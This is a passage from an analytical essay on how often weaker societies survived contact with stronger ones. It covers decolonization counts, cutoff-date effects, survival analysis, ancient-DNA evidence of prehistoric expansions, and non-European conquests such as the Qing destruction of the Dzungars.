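A single well-documented case can disprove the claim that a stronger society always conquers a weaker one soon after they meet, but it cannot show how often coexistence lasted. White explicitly argues that accommodation was possible, not that it was usual. He found many of the same customs west of the Missouri River but no lasting equivalent of the Great Lakes middle ground. The historian James Merrell found none on the Pennsylvania frontier, where misunderstandings produced only mistrust, and Henry Reynolds wrote that there was none in Australia.

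Historians also choose cases that have good records and an interesting story. Peoples who disappeared soon after contact left few documents, so historians write fewer books about them. Even in a well-recorded region, the evidence is uneven. White notes that crises produced the most records, which makes the Great Lakes seem more turbulent than they were for most of the years between 1680 and 1763.

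The table has the same weakness. If its twelve societies were a random sample, finding seven still self-governing after 100 years would give a 95% confidence interval of about 28% to 85% for the true rate. But the sample is not random. Four of the societies, the Quapaws, the Great Lakes Algonquians, the Comanches and the Mapuche, are included because historians have used them to demonstrate native power. Without them, the share still self-governing after 100 years falls from 58% (seven of twelve) to 38% (three of eight).

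## Decolonization and the choice of an end date

Most of Africa and much of Asia left European rule between 1945 and 1975, so a count of outcomes depends heavily on whether its cutoff date falls before or after those years.

### Two waves of independence

Our World in Data's *Number of European overseas colonies by region* (2023) uses COLDAT to count how many of today's countries were colonies of any of eight Western European powers in each year since 1462. Voronoi's *Charting the Historical Prevalence of European Overseas Colonies* lists the totals at fifty-year intervals, some of which appear below.

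| Year | 1500 | 1600 | 1700 | 1800 | 1850 | 1900 | 1950 | 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present-day countries under European rule | 3 | 28 | 43 | 45 | 32 | 84 | 82 | 0 |

The first wave of independence explains the dip in 1850. The United States and Haiti broke away first. In 1808 Napoleon occupied Spain and deposed its king, leaving Spanish America without a government that everyone accepted. Local elites set up their own governments, and years of war with royalists followed. By Becker's dates, European rule ended in 19 countries of the Americas between 1783 and 1829. The total fell by only 13 between 1800 and 1850 because Europeans were also taking new colonies, such as Algeria and New Zealand.

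The dip would look different in a count of people. India is missing from the 1850 total because COLDAT's last-date rule starts British rule there in 1857, although the East India Company already governed most of the country. The Dominican Republic is counted even though it was independent from 1844 to 1861, because COLDAT gives each coloniser only one start date and one end date per country and so cannot show that Spain left and came back.

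The total then more than doubled, mainly because European states divided up Africa. Voronoi's *A century ago, around half of today's independent countries were European colonies* puts the peak at nearly 100 countries. Becker's 2019 list has 95 in both 1914 and 1923, although Australia, Canada and South Africa had dropped out by 1923, while Syria, Lebanon and other former Ottoman lands had come under British or French mandates.

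The second wave began after the Second World War. European rule ended in 79 countries between 1945 and 1975, starting with Syria, Lebanon and Jordan in 1946 and British India in 1947. Seventeen African countries became independent in 1960. Portugal resisted decolonization until 1974, when officers tired of its African wars overthrew the government in Lisbon. Its remaining large colonies left Portuguese rule within two years. Brunei was the last country in Becker's list to leave European rule, in 1984.

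### The United Nations count and Resolution 1514

When the United Nations was founded in 1945, about 750 million people, almost a third of humanity, lived in territories that depended on colonial powers. That share was close to the 34% in Lenin's table for 1914. More than 80 former colonies have since become independent, and fewer than two million people, about 0.02% of the world's population, live in the 17 territories that the UN still classes as non-self-governing.

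The 750 million must include British India, which had about 400 million people, because all the other colonies together had far fewer than 750 million. The second wave was therefore half over in 1947 when measured by people, but only in 1963 when measured by COLDAT's countries.

On 14 December 1960 the General Assembly adopted Resolution 1514, the Declaration on the Granting of Independence to Colonial Countries and Peoples, by 89 votes to none. Nine states abstained, including Britain, France, Portugal and the United States. The resolution declared that all peoples have a right to self-determination, and that a territory's lack of political or economic preparation should never serve as a pretext for delaying independence, as colonial governments had often argued it should. The resolution also condemned attempts to disrupt a country's national unity or divide its territory. In practice, this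 gave the right of self-determination to colonies within their existing borders and withheld it from most of the separate peoples inside them.

A companion resolution, 1541, came a day later. It applied the duty to report on a territory chiefly to places geographically separate from the ruling state and ethnically or culturally distinct from it. Native Americans in Arizona and the peoples of Siberia were not separated from their rulers by sea, so they did not qualify. The resolution also accepted three routes to self-government: independence, free association with an independent state, and integration into one.

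Removal from the list is therefore weaker evidence of decolonization than it seems. The first list, from 1946, had 72 territories, according to the United Nations (2020). Alaska and Hawaii left it in 1959 by becoming American states. Puerto Rico left in 1953, the year after its own constitution took effect, although Congress kept ultimate authority over it. Adding its roughly three million inhabitants would more than double the population of the remaining territories. The General Assembly has also added territories to the list, including Oman and what is now Djibouti in 1965, the Comoros in 1972 and New Caledonia in 1986.

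### The remaining territories in late 2026

Britain administers ten of the 17 territories, the United States three, France two and New Zealand one. The last is Western Sahara, which Spain left in 1976 and Morocco mostly controls. COLDAT has no row for Western Sahara. Instead, it has Spanish rule in both Morocco and Mauritania lasting until 1975, apparently because those two countries divided the territory between them. COLDAT therefore treats Spanish rule there as finished, while the list of 17 still counts the territory as an open case.

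If the 17 territories were added to Becker's 128 former colonies, 12% of the combined list would still be under outside rule, but only 0.02% of its population. The 12% would be a poor measure of how native peoples fared, because Bermuda, St Helena and the Falkland Islands had no inhabitants when Europeans found them, and in 2013 all but three of about 1,500 Falkland voters chose to stay British.

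New Caledonia, which France annexed in 1853, is closer to the cases this count is about. The indigenous Kanak make up about two-fifths of its population. Voters rejected independence in 2018 and 2020 by narrowing margins, and again in 2021, when most supporters of independence boycotted the vote. In *Nouveaux rapports de force en Nouvelle-Calédonie* (2026), the Basque nationalist weekly Enbata describes a territory exhausted by the 2024 riots and a crisis in its nickel industry, and blames President Emmanuel Macron for reviving tensions that earlier agreements had eased.

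An agreement signed at Bougival in July 2025 would have created a "State of New Caledonia" within France, with its own nationality and wider powers. By September 2026 one independence party, the UPM, regarded the agreement as dead but wanted to keep the state, the nationality and the wider powers in future talks, as Les Nouvelles Calédoniennes' *L’UPM acte la fin de Bougival et se tourne vers 2027* (2026) reports. In Les Nouvelles Calédoniennes' *Avenir institutionnel* (2026), published on 25 November, France's overseas minister accepts the local parties' choice to wait until Macron's term ends in 2027 before resuming talks. The outcome is still open, and if another vote ever settles it, the result will depend heavily on whether recent settlers can take part.

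The Chagos Islands in the Indian Ocean are not on the list. Britain detached them from Mauritius in 1965, three years before Mauritian independence, and then removed the inhabitants to make room for an American base on Diego Garcia. In 2019 the International Court of Justice advised that Britain had not lawfully completed the decolonisation of Mauritius. A treaty of May 2025 would give Mauritius sovereignty and let Britain keep extensive rights over Diego Garcia for 99 years.

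Britain has still not ratified the treaty. The Institute for Security Studies' *Has Mauritius Lost Its Agency in the Chagos Deal?* (2026) attributes the delay to the United States withdrawing its support amid quarrels with Britain over Greenland and the use of the base against Iran. In November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, said he wanted to "recast the arrangement", according to Anadolu Agency's *British premier seeks to ‘recast’ UK-Mauritius deal over Chagos Islands* (2026). Le Mauricien's *Chagos : un ultimatum diplomatique avant fin décembre* (2026) reports that the two governments promised a joint plan by the end of the year and that Mauritius is considering legal action if that fails.

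COLDAT dates the end of British rule in Mauritius to 1968, so the dispute over the Chagos Islands does not affect its count. Even a completed transfer would settle only which state owns the islands. The Chagossians, most of whom descend from enslaved Africans and Indian labourers, would still need to return before their community there could count as recovered.

### One set of countries at five cutoff dates

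The next table covers Becker's 128 former colonies and uses the last-date rule. Only the cutoff changes, while the set of countries and the definition of colonial rule stay fixed. The column for countries where colonial rule had ended includes a few that were between two colonisers.

| Cutoff | Not yet colonised | Under European rule | European rule had ended | Share under rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
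| 1800 | 78 | 45 | 5 | 35% |
| 1914 | 10 | 95 | 23 | 74% |
| 1945 | 1 | 91 | 36 | 71% |
| 1975 | 0 | 22 | 106 | 17% |
| 2026 | 0 | 0 | 128 | 0% |

Depending on the end date, the subjugation rate can be anywhere from zero to 74%, even if researchers agree on when each country was colonised and became independent. The rate is low in 1800 because most of these countries had not yet been colonised, and low in 1975 because most had been colonised and had since become independent. If the rate covers only countries that Europeans had already colonised, it falls at each later date, from 90% in 1800 to 81% in 1914, 72% in 1945, 17% in 1975 and zero today.

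We can learn very little from the zero for 2026, because COLDAT contains only countries that are now sovereign. The 1975 figure is sensitive to the exact year chosen. It includes five Portuguese colonies because Portugal left during 1975. It also includes Morocco and Mauritania, which had governed themselves since 1956 and 1960. Moving the cutoff to 1976 lowers the share to 11%.

Counting countries under other rulers would raise the later figures. In 1945 the United States, Japan, Australia, New Zealand and South Africa ruled seven more of the 128 countries, including the Philippines and Namibia, and adding these brings that year's share to 77%. East Timor is no longer counted as a colony after 1975, but Indonesia invaded it that December, and it became independent only in 2002.

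### Years under foreign rule

Measuring how long colonial rule lasted avoids some of these problems. A yes-or-no record treats Yemen, which spent eight years under Britain by the last-date rule, the same as Cape Verde, which spent 513 under Portugal. The median duration is 90 years for all 128 countries, 297 for the 35 in the Americas and 72 for the other 93. Together, the 128 countries spent about 30% of the time since 1492 under European rule.

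Our World in Data publishes a running total of each country's years under colonial rule, which stops growing when that rule ends. The last of these countries left European rule in 1984, so any later cutoff gives the same durations. An earlier cutoff censors the durations of countries still under colonial rule at that date. By Becker's last dates, a 1914 cutoff would count 57 years of British rule in India and omit the remaining 33.

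Survival analysis is the usual way to deal with such unfinished cases. Medical researchers use it when a study ends while some patients are still alive. Each patient contributes to the estimate for as long as the researchers observed them, so the researchers neither discard the surviving patients nor assume they will never die.

The most common version, the Kaplan–Meier estimate, works through the ages at which cases end. At each such age, the analyst takes the number of cases still under observation (*n*) and the number that end there (*d*), and works out the share that continues. Multiplying these shares gives the estimated chance of lasting beyond time *t*:

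S(*t*) = ∏ (1 − *d*/*n*)

Suppose an empire has taken ten colonies. Two become independent after 50 years, so 80% continue. The empire acquired three of the others only 60 years ago, so their later outcomes are still unknown. Of the remaining five, one becomes independent after 100 years, so 80% of those continue. The estimated chance that a colony lasts more than a century is therefore 0.8 × 0.8, or 64%. A simple count of the colonies still under foreign rule, seven of the ten, would give 70%.

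This method corrects for cases that are young when the count stops. But it assumes that they will end at the same rate as earlier cases did at the same age, which is badly wrong for colonial rule. By 1914, 49 of Becker's countries had been under European rule for a century or more. Of the countries that had left it for good, Haiti had done so soonest, after 139 years. A Kaplan–Meier estimate made that year would therefore give a colony a 100% chance of remaining one for at least a century. Another 69 countries had been colonies for less than a century in 1914, and European rule ended in 65 of them before it had lasted 100 years.

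A model could let the chance of independence vary with the calendar year as well as with the age of the colony, but the data available in 1914 could not have shown what that chance would be in 1960. The end dates also cluster after Napoleon's invasion of Spain, the Second World War and the Lisbon coup, so the 128 dates provide far fewer than 128 independent pieces of evidence.

An analyst who counts peoples instead of countries must also account for those that have died out, because they can no longer regain self-government. Treating them as unfinished cases assumes that they would have recovered at the same rate as the others, which overstates the chance of recovery. It is better to treat destruction and independence as competing outcomes and estimate the chance of each.

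### Whether to judge the record early or late

The argument for a late cutoff is that colonial rule proved temporary almost everywhere it covered a large population. Stopping the count in 1914, when the empires were near their greatest extent, means recording a temporary stage as the outcome. It also leaves countries that Europeans colonised late, such as Niger, no time to become independent. The latest date with good records is the natural choice for counting who governs each territory.

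Other outcomes are harder to reverse. Congo's independence in 1960 could not undo the deaths under King Leopold's regime. Most colonial borders also remained. In 1964 Africa's new governments agreed to respect them, partly because redrawing them could have started wars across the continent. In Angola's 2014 census, nearly forty years after Portugal left, 71% of people spoke Portuguese at home. A later cutoff cannot improve the result for deaths, and it may make the result for language worse.

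Peoples without a state often passed from one outside ruler to another. The Netherlands recognised Indonesia's independence in 1949 but kept western New Guinea until 1962, so Becker's list dates the end of Dutch rule in Indonesia to 1962. Indonesia took over the territory in 1963. In 1969 it had about 1,000 chosen representatives decide on independence on behalf of some 800,000 Papuans, and they agreed unanimously to stay with Indonesia. Although 1962 appears in a table of countries as the end of colonial rule, many Papuans regard it as a change of rulers.

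It is also uncertain how many colonies in the second wave would have won independence without the two world wars. The wars left Britain, France and the Netherlands short of money and troops, and Japan's victories in 1941 and 1942 showed that Europeans could lose their Asian colonies within months. Afterwards, the United States and the Soviet Union had reasons to oppose the old empires. If independence depended on stronger states fighting one another, how often it occurred is weak evidence about cases where the stronger side stays united.

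That argument goes too far if it gives colonised people no part in the result. India had a mass nationalist movement well before 1939. Portugal stayed neutral in the Second World War and still lost its empire, after guerrillas in three African colonies had worn down its army. The world wars probably brought independence forward by decades in many places, but nobody can say what the count for 2026 would have been without them.

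### Neocolonialism

Kwame Nkrumah, who led Ghana to independence in 1957, denied that formal sovereignty had ended foreign rule. In *Neo-Colonialism, the Last Stage of Imperialism* (1965), he described a state that is "in theory, independent and has all the outward trappings of international sovereignty" while outsiders direct its economy and, through it, its politics. They did this by owning mines and plantations, influencing export prices, attaching conditions to aid, and controlling currencies and banks. He thought the arrangement could be worse than colonial rule in one respect, since the outside power no longer had to answer at home for what happened. He argued that the new African states were too small to resist alone and needed to unite.

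On this view, many of the 128 countries should count as semi-colonies, much like Persia in 1914. In 2025 fourteen African countries used the CFA franc, which France created in 1945 and still guaranteed, and which is pegged to the euro. If outside control over money is enough to make a country subject, the share under foreign rule today is at least 11% instead of zero.

The same example supports a reply to Nkrumah. Guinea gave up the currency in 1960 and Mauritania in 1973, which no colony could have done on its own authority. Two current members, Equatorial Guinea and Guinea-Bissau, were never French colonies and chose to join in 1985 and 1997. Other governments used their sovereignty against the former rulers' interests. Egypt nationalised the Suez Canal in 1956, Algeria took majority control of French oil companies in 1971, and Niger expelled French troops in 2023.

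A colony could lose resources by leaving. When Guinea voted in 1958 for immediate independence, French officials pulled out at once and took equipment and records with them. Nkrumah was right that a poor state with few buyers for its exports may have little room to choose, and a yes-or-no record of sovereignty does not show this. But economic dependence is a matter of degree, and a test that included every country reliant on foreign capital would have included Canada for much of the twentieth century. A count can record economic dependence separately, on a scale, and keep "subjugation" for countries whose governments cannot legally refuse an outside ruler's orders.

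## Expansions by non-European societies and failed European ones

All 128 former colonies in Becker's list came under European rule at some time, so the stronger side won at least once in each. A base rate for contact between unequal societies must also include the contacts in which the stronger side lost or gave up. Suppose 100 societies each meet a stronger one, 60 lose their independence, and 15 of those 60 later die out. A historian who studies only the conquests will calculate a destruction rate of 25%, although the rate for all the contacts is 15%.

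Lists of European colonies also leave out other peoples' conquests. The New York Journal of Books review of Sharman's *Empires of the Weak* reports the argument that European expansion between 1500 and 1800 could not compare with that of the Asian empires. This is true of population, since the Mughals and the Qing dynasty of China each ruled more than 100 million people, but not of territory, because Spain alone claimed far more land than the Mughals. A wider sample would include the Asian conquests, prehistoric migrations and failed European ventures.

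### Farmers in Europe

Migrants from Anatolia, in today's Turkey, brought farming to Europe from about 6500 BCE. Olalde, Altena and colleagues (2026), in *Lasting Lower Rhine-Meuse forager ancestry shaped Bell Beaker expansion*, estimate that the farmers' ancestry replaced 70% to 100% of local hunter-gatherer ancestry. In Britain the replacement was complete, according to *Population genomics of post-glacial western Eurasia*, which analysed more than 1,600 ancient genomes. The same study found a boundary running from the Black Sea to the Baltic, east of which ancestry hardly changed while farmers took over the west.

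Like the shares in the migration matrix, ancestry turnover does not measure deaths. In *Local increases in admixture with hunter-gatherers followed the initial expansion of Neolithic* (2025), Tsoupas, Reyna-Blanco and colleagues simulated the spread of farmers from Anatolia to central Europe and compared the results with DNA from 67 ancient people. The best-fitting simulations had about five farmers for every hunter-gatherer and little competition between the two groups. If 5,000 farmers and 1,000 hunter-gatherers merged completely and peacefully, the turnover would be 83%, so the lower part of the 70% to 100% range doesn't require killing. A turnover close to 100% needs a further explanation, such as disease, violence, lost hunting grounds or many more immigrants.

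The weaker side did best in the wetlands of the lower Rhine and Meuse, where hunter-gatherer ancestry was still about half of the total some three thousand years after it had dwindled in most of Europe. Olalde and colleagues found only hunter-gatherer Y-chromosome lineages in 43 men from the early farming era, but 50 of 71 maternal lineages came from farmers. Local communities had apparently taken in farmer women, and they adopted some farming while continuing to hunt and fish. A count based on whether communities survived would class these hunter-gatherers as having absorbed some of the newcomers.

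In Denmark and Britain, newcomers later replaced the farmers too. Farmers had abruptly replaced Denmark's hunter-gatherers about 5,900 years ago, and *100 ancient genomes show repeated population turnovers in Neolithic Denmark* reports that migrants with ancestry from the eastern steppe replaced the farmers just as quickly a thousand years later. In Britain, newcomers who used Bell Beaker pottery replaced 90% to 100% of the farmers' ancestry after 2500 BCE. Britain's first farmers therefore count as winners if the cutoff date is 3000 BCE, but as losers if it is 2000 BCE.

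Nobody wrote down the languages of the hunter-gatherers or the first farmers. Most linguists think Basque is the only living language of western Europe that was there before the Indo-European languages arrived. The hunter-gatherers' languages have probably all died out.

### Bantu speakers in Africa

About 350 million Africans, spread across 9 million km², speak at least one of the more than 500 Bantu languages. *The genetic legacy of the expansion of Bantu-speaking peoples in Africa* (Fortes-Lima, Burgarella and colleagues, 2023) dates the start of the Bantu expansion, in western Africa, to between 6,000 and 4,000 years ago. The researchers studied the DNA of 1,763 people and found that Bantu speakers had mixed with different local peoples in each region, such as rainforest hunter-gatherers in the west and the Khoe-San (hunter-gatherers and herders) in the south.

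The amount of mixing between Bantu speakers and earlier inhabitants varied greatly. In *Whole genomes from Angola and Mozambique inform about the origins and dispersals*, Tallman, Sungo and colleagues (2023) sequenced 350 genomes from Cabinda, a northern exclave of Angola, and from Maputo in Mozambique. On average, only 1% of ancestry in the Cabinda sample and 3% in the Maputo one came from earlier inhabitants. Farther south, in South Africa and southern Botswana, Bantu speakers mixed more with the Khoe-San, mostly about 600 to 750 years ago.

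Hunter-gatherers live at low densities, so even the 3% could result from complete absorption if farmers outnumbered them 32 to one. The figure also leaves out those who stayed separate. *Deep history of cultural and linguistic evolution among Central African hunter-gatherers* (Padilla-Iglesias, Blanco-Portillo and colleagues, 2024) covers ten of the many hunter-gatherer peoples who still live in the Congo Basin. These ten peoples speak 13 languages, all of which spread with farmers. But they share 23 words for musical instruments, including 15 that none of their farming neighbours use. Women in groups more than 2,000 km apart play the same two-stringed bow and call it *ngbídí*. Such words are probably remnants of their lost languages.

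The ten cases here would count as survivals if the unit were the people, but as losses if it were the language. Some older languages survive elsewhere, including those of the Khoe-San in southern Africa and the Hadza in Tanzania.

### Austronesian speakers in the Pacific

Speakers of Austronesian languages spread from Taiwan through island Southeast Asia and reached the islands off New Guinea about 3,300 years ago. Some sailed on to Vanuatu, Tonga and Palau. Nobody lived there yet, so these settlements were not contacts and do not belong in a base rate.

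But people had lived in and around New Guinea for about 50,000 years. Nägele, Kinaston and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of human dispersals and local interactions on the genetic diversity*, analysed ancient DNA from the region and concluded that the newcomers and the locals did not mix for centuries. In two neighbouring south-coast communities from the past 540 years, Papuan ancestry was typically about 80% in one and 40% to 55% in the other. *Leveraging known Pacific colonisation times to test models for the ancestry of Southeast Asians*, a study of maternal lineages, argues that some of the Asian ancestry reached the region thousands of years before the Austronesian languages. If so, more of the earlier ancestry survived than these figures suggest.

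Language and descent often did not spread together. *The Genetic Structure of Pacific Islanders* found an identifiable Austronesian genetic signature in only about half of the Melanesian groups that speak Oceanic languages, a branch of Austronesian. In the Philippines, *Bayesian phylogenetic analysis of Philippine languages supports a rapid migration of Malayo-Polynesian languages* identified ten occasions in the past 2,000 years when "Negrito" peoples, descendants of earlier foragers, adopted Austronesian languages. Hundreds of Papuan languages survive in New Guinea.

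The opposite happened in Vanuatu. Its first settlers had almost entirely East Asian ancestry, but most Indigenous people there now have over 80% Papuan ancestry (Liu, Eakin and colleagues, 2026, *Papuan Admixture Predated the Settlement of Palau*). Papuan migrants, mostly men, began arriving about 2,500 years ago, yet the islanders still speak Austronesian languages. *Language continuity despite population replacement in Remote Oceania* (Posth, Naegele and colleagues, 2018) calls this combination extremely rare and perhaps unprecedented.

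The Papuan migrants had no obvious technological advantage over the people they replaced. *Population discontinuity in the Paris Basin linked to evidence of the Neolithic decline* reports that farmers from southern France and Iberia had largely replaced another farming population near Paris by 2900 BCE, and they had no obvious technological advantage either. A large turnover in ancestry is therefore poor evidence that the newcomers were the stronger society, and some prehistoric replacements may not belong in this reference class.

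| Expansion | Earlier ancestry that remained | Earlier languages |
|---|---|---|
| Farmers into Europe | 0% to 30% in most regions, about 50% in the Rhine–Meuse wetlands | Probably all lost |
| Bantu speakers into central and southern Africa | 1% in Cabinda and 3% in Maputo, more farther south | Mostly lost, but Khoe-San languages survive |
| Austronesian speakers around New Guinea | About 40% to 80% in two south-coast communities | Hundreds survive |

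### Recorded conquests outside the overseas empires

The Qing destruction of the Dzungars is among the clearest cases of deliberate annihilation. The Dzungars were western Mongols whose khanate covered much of Central Asia. Qing armies conquered it in 1755, and when the Dzungar leader Amursana rebelled, the Qianlong Emperor ordered his troops to exterminate the Dzungars. By 1758, war and disease had killed 70% to 80% of them. Estimates of the dead range from 420,000 to 800,000. Related western Mongol peoples, such as the Kalmyks in Russia, still exist, so the case counts as destruction if the unit is the Dzungars but not if it is the western Mongols as a whole.

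Vietnam's conquest of Champa, a group of kingdoms on the coast of what is now central and southern Vietnam, took much longer. Champa was at times the stronger of the two, and its troops sacked the Vietnamese capital in 1371. Vietnam captured the main Cham capital in 1471 and annexed the last Cham principality in 1832. About 180,000 Cham live in Vietnam today, and many still speak Cham. They are a subjugated people under this count's definitions, although they are also citizens of an independent country.

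The Ainu of northern Japan traded with the Japanese for centuries before Japan annexed Hokkaido in 1869. Settlers soon outnumbered them, and an 1899 law pushed them towards farming and Japanese schooling. Some 13,000 people in Hokkaido identified as Ainu in a 2017 survey, but hardly anyone still speaks Ainu as a mother tongue. The Ainu would therefore count as assimilated if the measure were language, but not if it were identity.

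Russian forces crossed the Urals in the early 1580s and reached the Pacific in 1639, collecting tribute in furs from the peoples they subdued. Outcomes for the indigenous peoples differed widely. The Sakha of north-eastern Siberia now number nearly half a million, while epidemics and violence reduced the Itelmens of Kamchatka to a small fraction of their population, and some smaller peoples merged into their neighbours. The Chukchi, in the far north-east, fought so effectively that Russia gave up its war against them in the 1760s.

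In 1835 about 900 Māori sailed on a European ship to the Chatham Islands, east of New Zealand. Some 1,700 Moriori lived there. They were descended from the same Polynesian settlers as the Māori and had a tradition of not killing in war. The invaders killed about 300 of them and enslaved the rest. By 1862, 101 were left, a fall of 94%. Nearly a thousand people identified as Moriori in New Zealand's 2018 census, although many books had described the Moriori as extinct.

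### Failed expansions and conquests by the less advanced side

Norse settlers reached Greenland around 985 and built a small base in Newfoundland, part of the region they called Vinland, where they were cutting wood in 1021. They had iron weapons and ocean-going ships, which the native peoples lacked, but they were few and far from home, and they soon left Newfoundland. The sagas describe fights with the inhabitants as one reason.

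The Norse lasted in Greenland until the fifteenth century. By then the ancestors of today's Inuit had arrived from the west with kayaks and harpoons, which suited the Arctic better than Norse livestock did. The Inuit outlasted the Norse and remain the majority, although Denmark colonised the island from 1721. *Cultural extinction in evolutionary perspective* describes an earlier population there, unrelated to Native Americans, whom the ancestors of the Inuit replaced.

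Europeans also lost many early battles in Africa and Asia. In 1510, Khoikhoi herders near the Cape of Good Hope killed Francisco de Almeida, who had just stepped down as Portugal's viceroy in India, and some sixty of his men. A Moroccan army destroyed a Portuguese one in 1578, and King Sebastian died in the battle. The Chinese commander Zheng Chenggong expelled the Dutch from Taiwan in 1662, and Omani forces took the Portuguese fortress at Mombasa in 1698. Against the Ottomans, European states lost more often than they won, according to the Times Higher Education review of Sharman's *Empires of the Weak*.

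Many of these victories only postponed conquest. The Dutch settled at the Cape in 1652, and Morocco came under French and Spanish protectorates in 1912. The Khoikhoi victory adds a success for the weaker side if each attempted conquest is a case, but it adds nothing if each people is a case, because the Khoikhoi are already counted by their final outcome.

The nomadic Mongols completed their conquest of China in 1279 and ruled it until 1368. The Manchus, from the north-east, took Beijing in 1644 and ruled until 1912. Both had far fewer people than China, which was also richer and more advanced in most crafts, and both governed partly through Chinese officials and institutions. After 1368 most of the Mongol court withdrew to the steppe and kept its own language. The Manchus gradually took up Chinese, the reverse of the usual colonial pattern, in which the conquered adopt the conquerors' language.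 About ten million people in China identify as Manchu today, but very few grew up speaking Manchu.

### Measuring technological inequality

Counting these cases requires judging which side was stronger. Inferring strength from the result would make the count circular, since the stronger side would win by definition. Researchers have to score each society on evidence from before the contest, as Ertan and colleagues did with their list of technologies in use in 1500.

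Even a list of that kind may measure the wrong things. China had printing, large-scale ironworks and gunpowder, but the Mongols had better cavalry, and they recruited Chinese and Persian engineers to besiege Chinese cities. Techniques also spread quickly. The Dzungars learned to cast cannon with the help of a captured Swedish artillery officer. The Māori had acquired muskets from European traders only a few decades before they invaded the Chatham Islands, so a score based on their technology in 1800 would not have reflected the advantage they had in 1835.

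A strict rule might require one side to lead in all of production, weapons and political organisation. The Ainu, most of Siberia and the Khoikhoi would qualify, but the Cham and the Chinese would not. The rule would also exclude the Dzungars, who had firearms and a state, and the Moriori, because neither they nor the Māori had a state. These last two are the recorded cases closest to annihilation. Their exclusion doesn't mean that a large gap was safer, because large gaps also ended in destruction in Tasmania and the Caribbean. The two cases do suggest that the conqueror's aims and the size of the weaker people mattered as well as technology.

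### How the added cases change the rates

The next table gives the likely direction of change compared with a sample of European overseas conquests, using outcomes as they stand today.

| Cases added | Destruction | Subjugation | Assimilation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prehistoric farming expansions | Up | Down | Up |
| Qing, Vietnamese, Japanese, Russian and Māori conquests | Uncertain, probably slightly up | Up | Up |
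| Failed European ventures, one case per attempt | Down | Down | Down |
| Mongol and Manchu conquests, with China as the conquered side | Slightly down | Slightly down | Slightly down |

Counting overland conquests raises the share of cases that end in subjugation, because the conquered peoples seldom became independent. The Cham, the Ainu and most Siberian peoples still live in the states that conquered them, while nearly all the large overseas colonies have left European rule. China's classification depends on the cutoff date, and a cutoff of 1300 or 1700 would make it a case of subjugation rather than independence.

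If the Dzungars and the Moriori both count as destroyed, the five recorded conquests outside the overseas empires give a destruction rate of 40%. That rate is far too high, because historians remember these two cases for their brutality and because all of Siberia counts as a single case. If Siberia had 30 peoples and three of them ceased to exist as communities, counting each people separately would lower the rate to five in 34, or about 15%.

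Prehistory could have a larger effect. Suppose today's Bantu-speaking region once had one hunter-gatherer people per 20,000 km², or 450 in all, and 400 of them no longer exist as communities. Including all 450 in the earlier middle estimate of about 800 peoples lost out of 7,500 raises the share lost from 11% to 15%. These numbers are guesses, and DNA can't show how many of the 400 died out and how many joined their neighbours.

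### Gaps in the prehistoric record

Researchers can study an ancient population only if its bones survive with usable DNA, and cool climates preserve DNA better than hot ones. *BaTwa populations from Zambia retain ancestry of past hunter-gatherer groups* notes that nobody has yet found such remains for many regions and periods in Africa. A people that vanished there without descendants may never enter the count, which biases the estimated rate of destruction downwards. Europe has many well-preserved skeletons and had large population turnovers, so its overrepresentation biases the rate upwards.

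Failed migrations are also hard to detect. A few dozen settlers who died out after a generation would leave few graves and no living descendants, while a successful expansion leaves millions of descendants. The Norse base in Newfoundland lasted only briefly, and archaeologists looked for it because the sagas described the voyages. No sagas describe prehistoric ventures of the same size, so expansion probably looks more successful in the record than it was.

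Preservation can bias the evidence within a single small country. When the Corded Ware culture reached the Netherlands after 3000 BCE, people in the sandy uplands adopted all of it, including its burial mounds, while people in the wetlands adopted the pottery but not the burials. The three wetland skeletons that Olalde and colleagues tested had between zero and 16% of the newcomers' ancestry, which looks like a peaceful borrowing of ideas. But bones decay in the uplands, so nobody has DNA from the people buried under the mounds.

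## One set of contacts coded under different rules

Becker's countries, the ISD's states and Ethnologue's languages are different lists of cases, so their rates differ partly because of the lists and partly because of the coding rules. Applying several rules to one set of contacts shows how much the rules matter on their own.

The twelve contacts below illustrate the method. They are not a random sample, so their percentages do not estimate how often weaker societies survived. Three of the twelve (Ethiopia, Siam and Japan) are famous for escaping colonisation, a far higher share than in the earlier sample of West African states.

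### Twelve contacts in one table

"Self-governing" means that the society's own government ruled it, so the Mexica do not count as self-governing in 1914, even though Mexico was independent. "Territory in an independent state" applies regardless of who runs the state. "Native descendants in power" means that people who identify with the society or its successor nation control the national government. A people counts as surviving if a community still sees itself as that people. The language column shows whether most, some or none of the people's children grow up speaking the language. For the African and Asian cases, the start date marks a later confrontation with a Western power, not the arrival of the first European ship. A dagger marks a disputed entry.

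| Society and start date | Self-governing in 1914 | Territory in an independent state in 2026 | Native descendants in power in 2026 | People surviving | Children learning the language | Population at start (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taíno, 1492 | No | Yes† | No | No† | None | 0.1† |
| Mexica, 1519 | No | Yes | No† | Yes | Some | 20† |
| Mapuche, 1550 | No | Yes | No† | Yes | Some | 0.5† |
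| Haudenosaunee, 1609 | No† | Yes | No | Yes | Some | 0.02 |
| South-eastern Australia, 1788 | No | Yes | No | Yes† | None† | 0.1† |
| Māori, 1769 | No | Yes | No | Yes | Some | 0.1 |
| Hawaiʻi, 1778 | No | Yes† | No | Yes | Some | 0.3† |
| Bengal, 1757 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Most | 30 |
| Asante, 1807 | No | Yes | Yes† | Yes | Most | 1 |
| Ethiopia, 1885 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Most | 10† |
| Siam, 1855 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Most | 5 |
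| Japan, 1853 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Most | 32 |

The Taíno population figure is a compromise between two Florida Museum accounts. *Taíno Culture* gives estimates for Hispaniola from 100,000 to more than a million and leans towards the higher ones. *Ancient DNA retells story of Caribbean's first people* reports 10,000 to 50,000 for Hispaniola and Puerto Rico together. The territory entry is disputed because Hispaniola contains two independent states but Puerto Rico is still under American rule.

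Some present-day Taíno also dispute that their people ceased to exist. National Geographic's *Meet the survivors of a ‘paper genocide’* reports that Puerto Rico's census listed 2,300 "pure Indians" in 1787 and none in 1802. Officials probably reclassified most of them, since 2,300 people are unlikely to have died out in fifteen years without anyone recording a disaster. That makes the census poor evidence of extinction, but reclassification does not show that a Taíno community continued afterwards.

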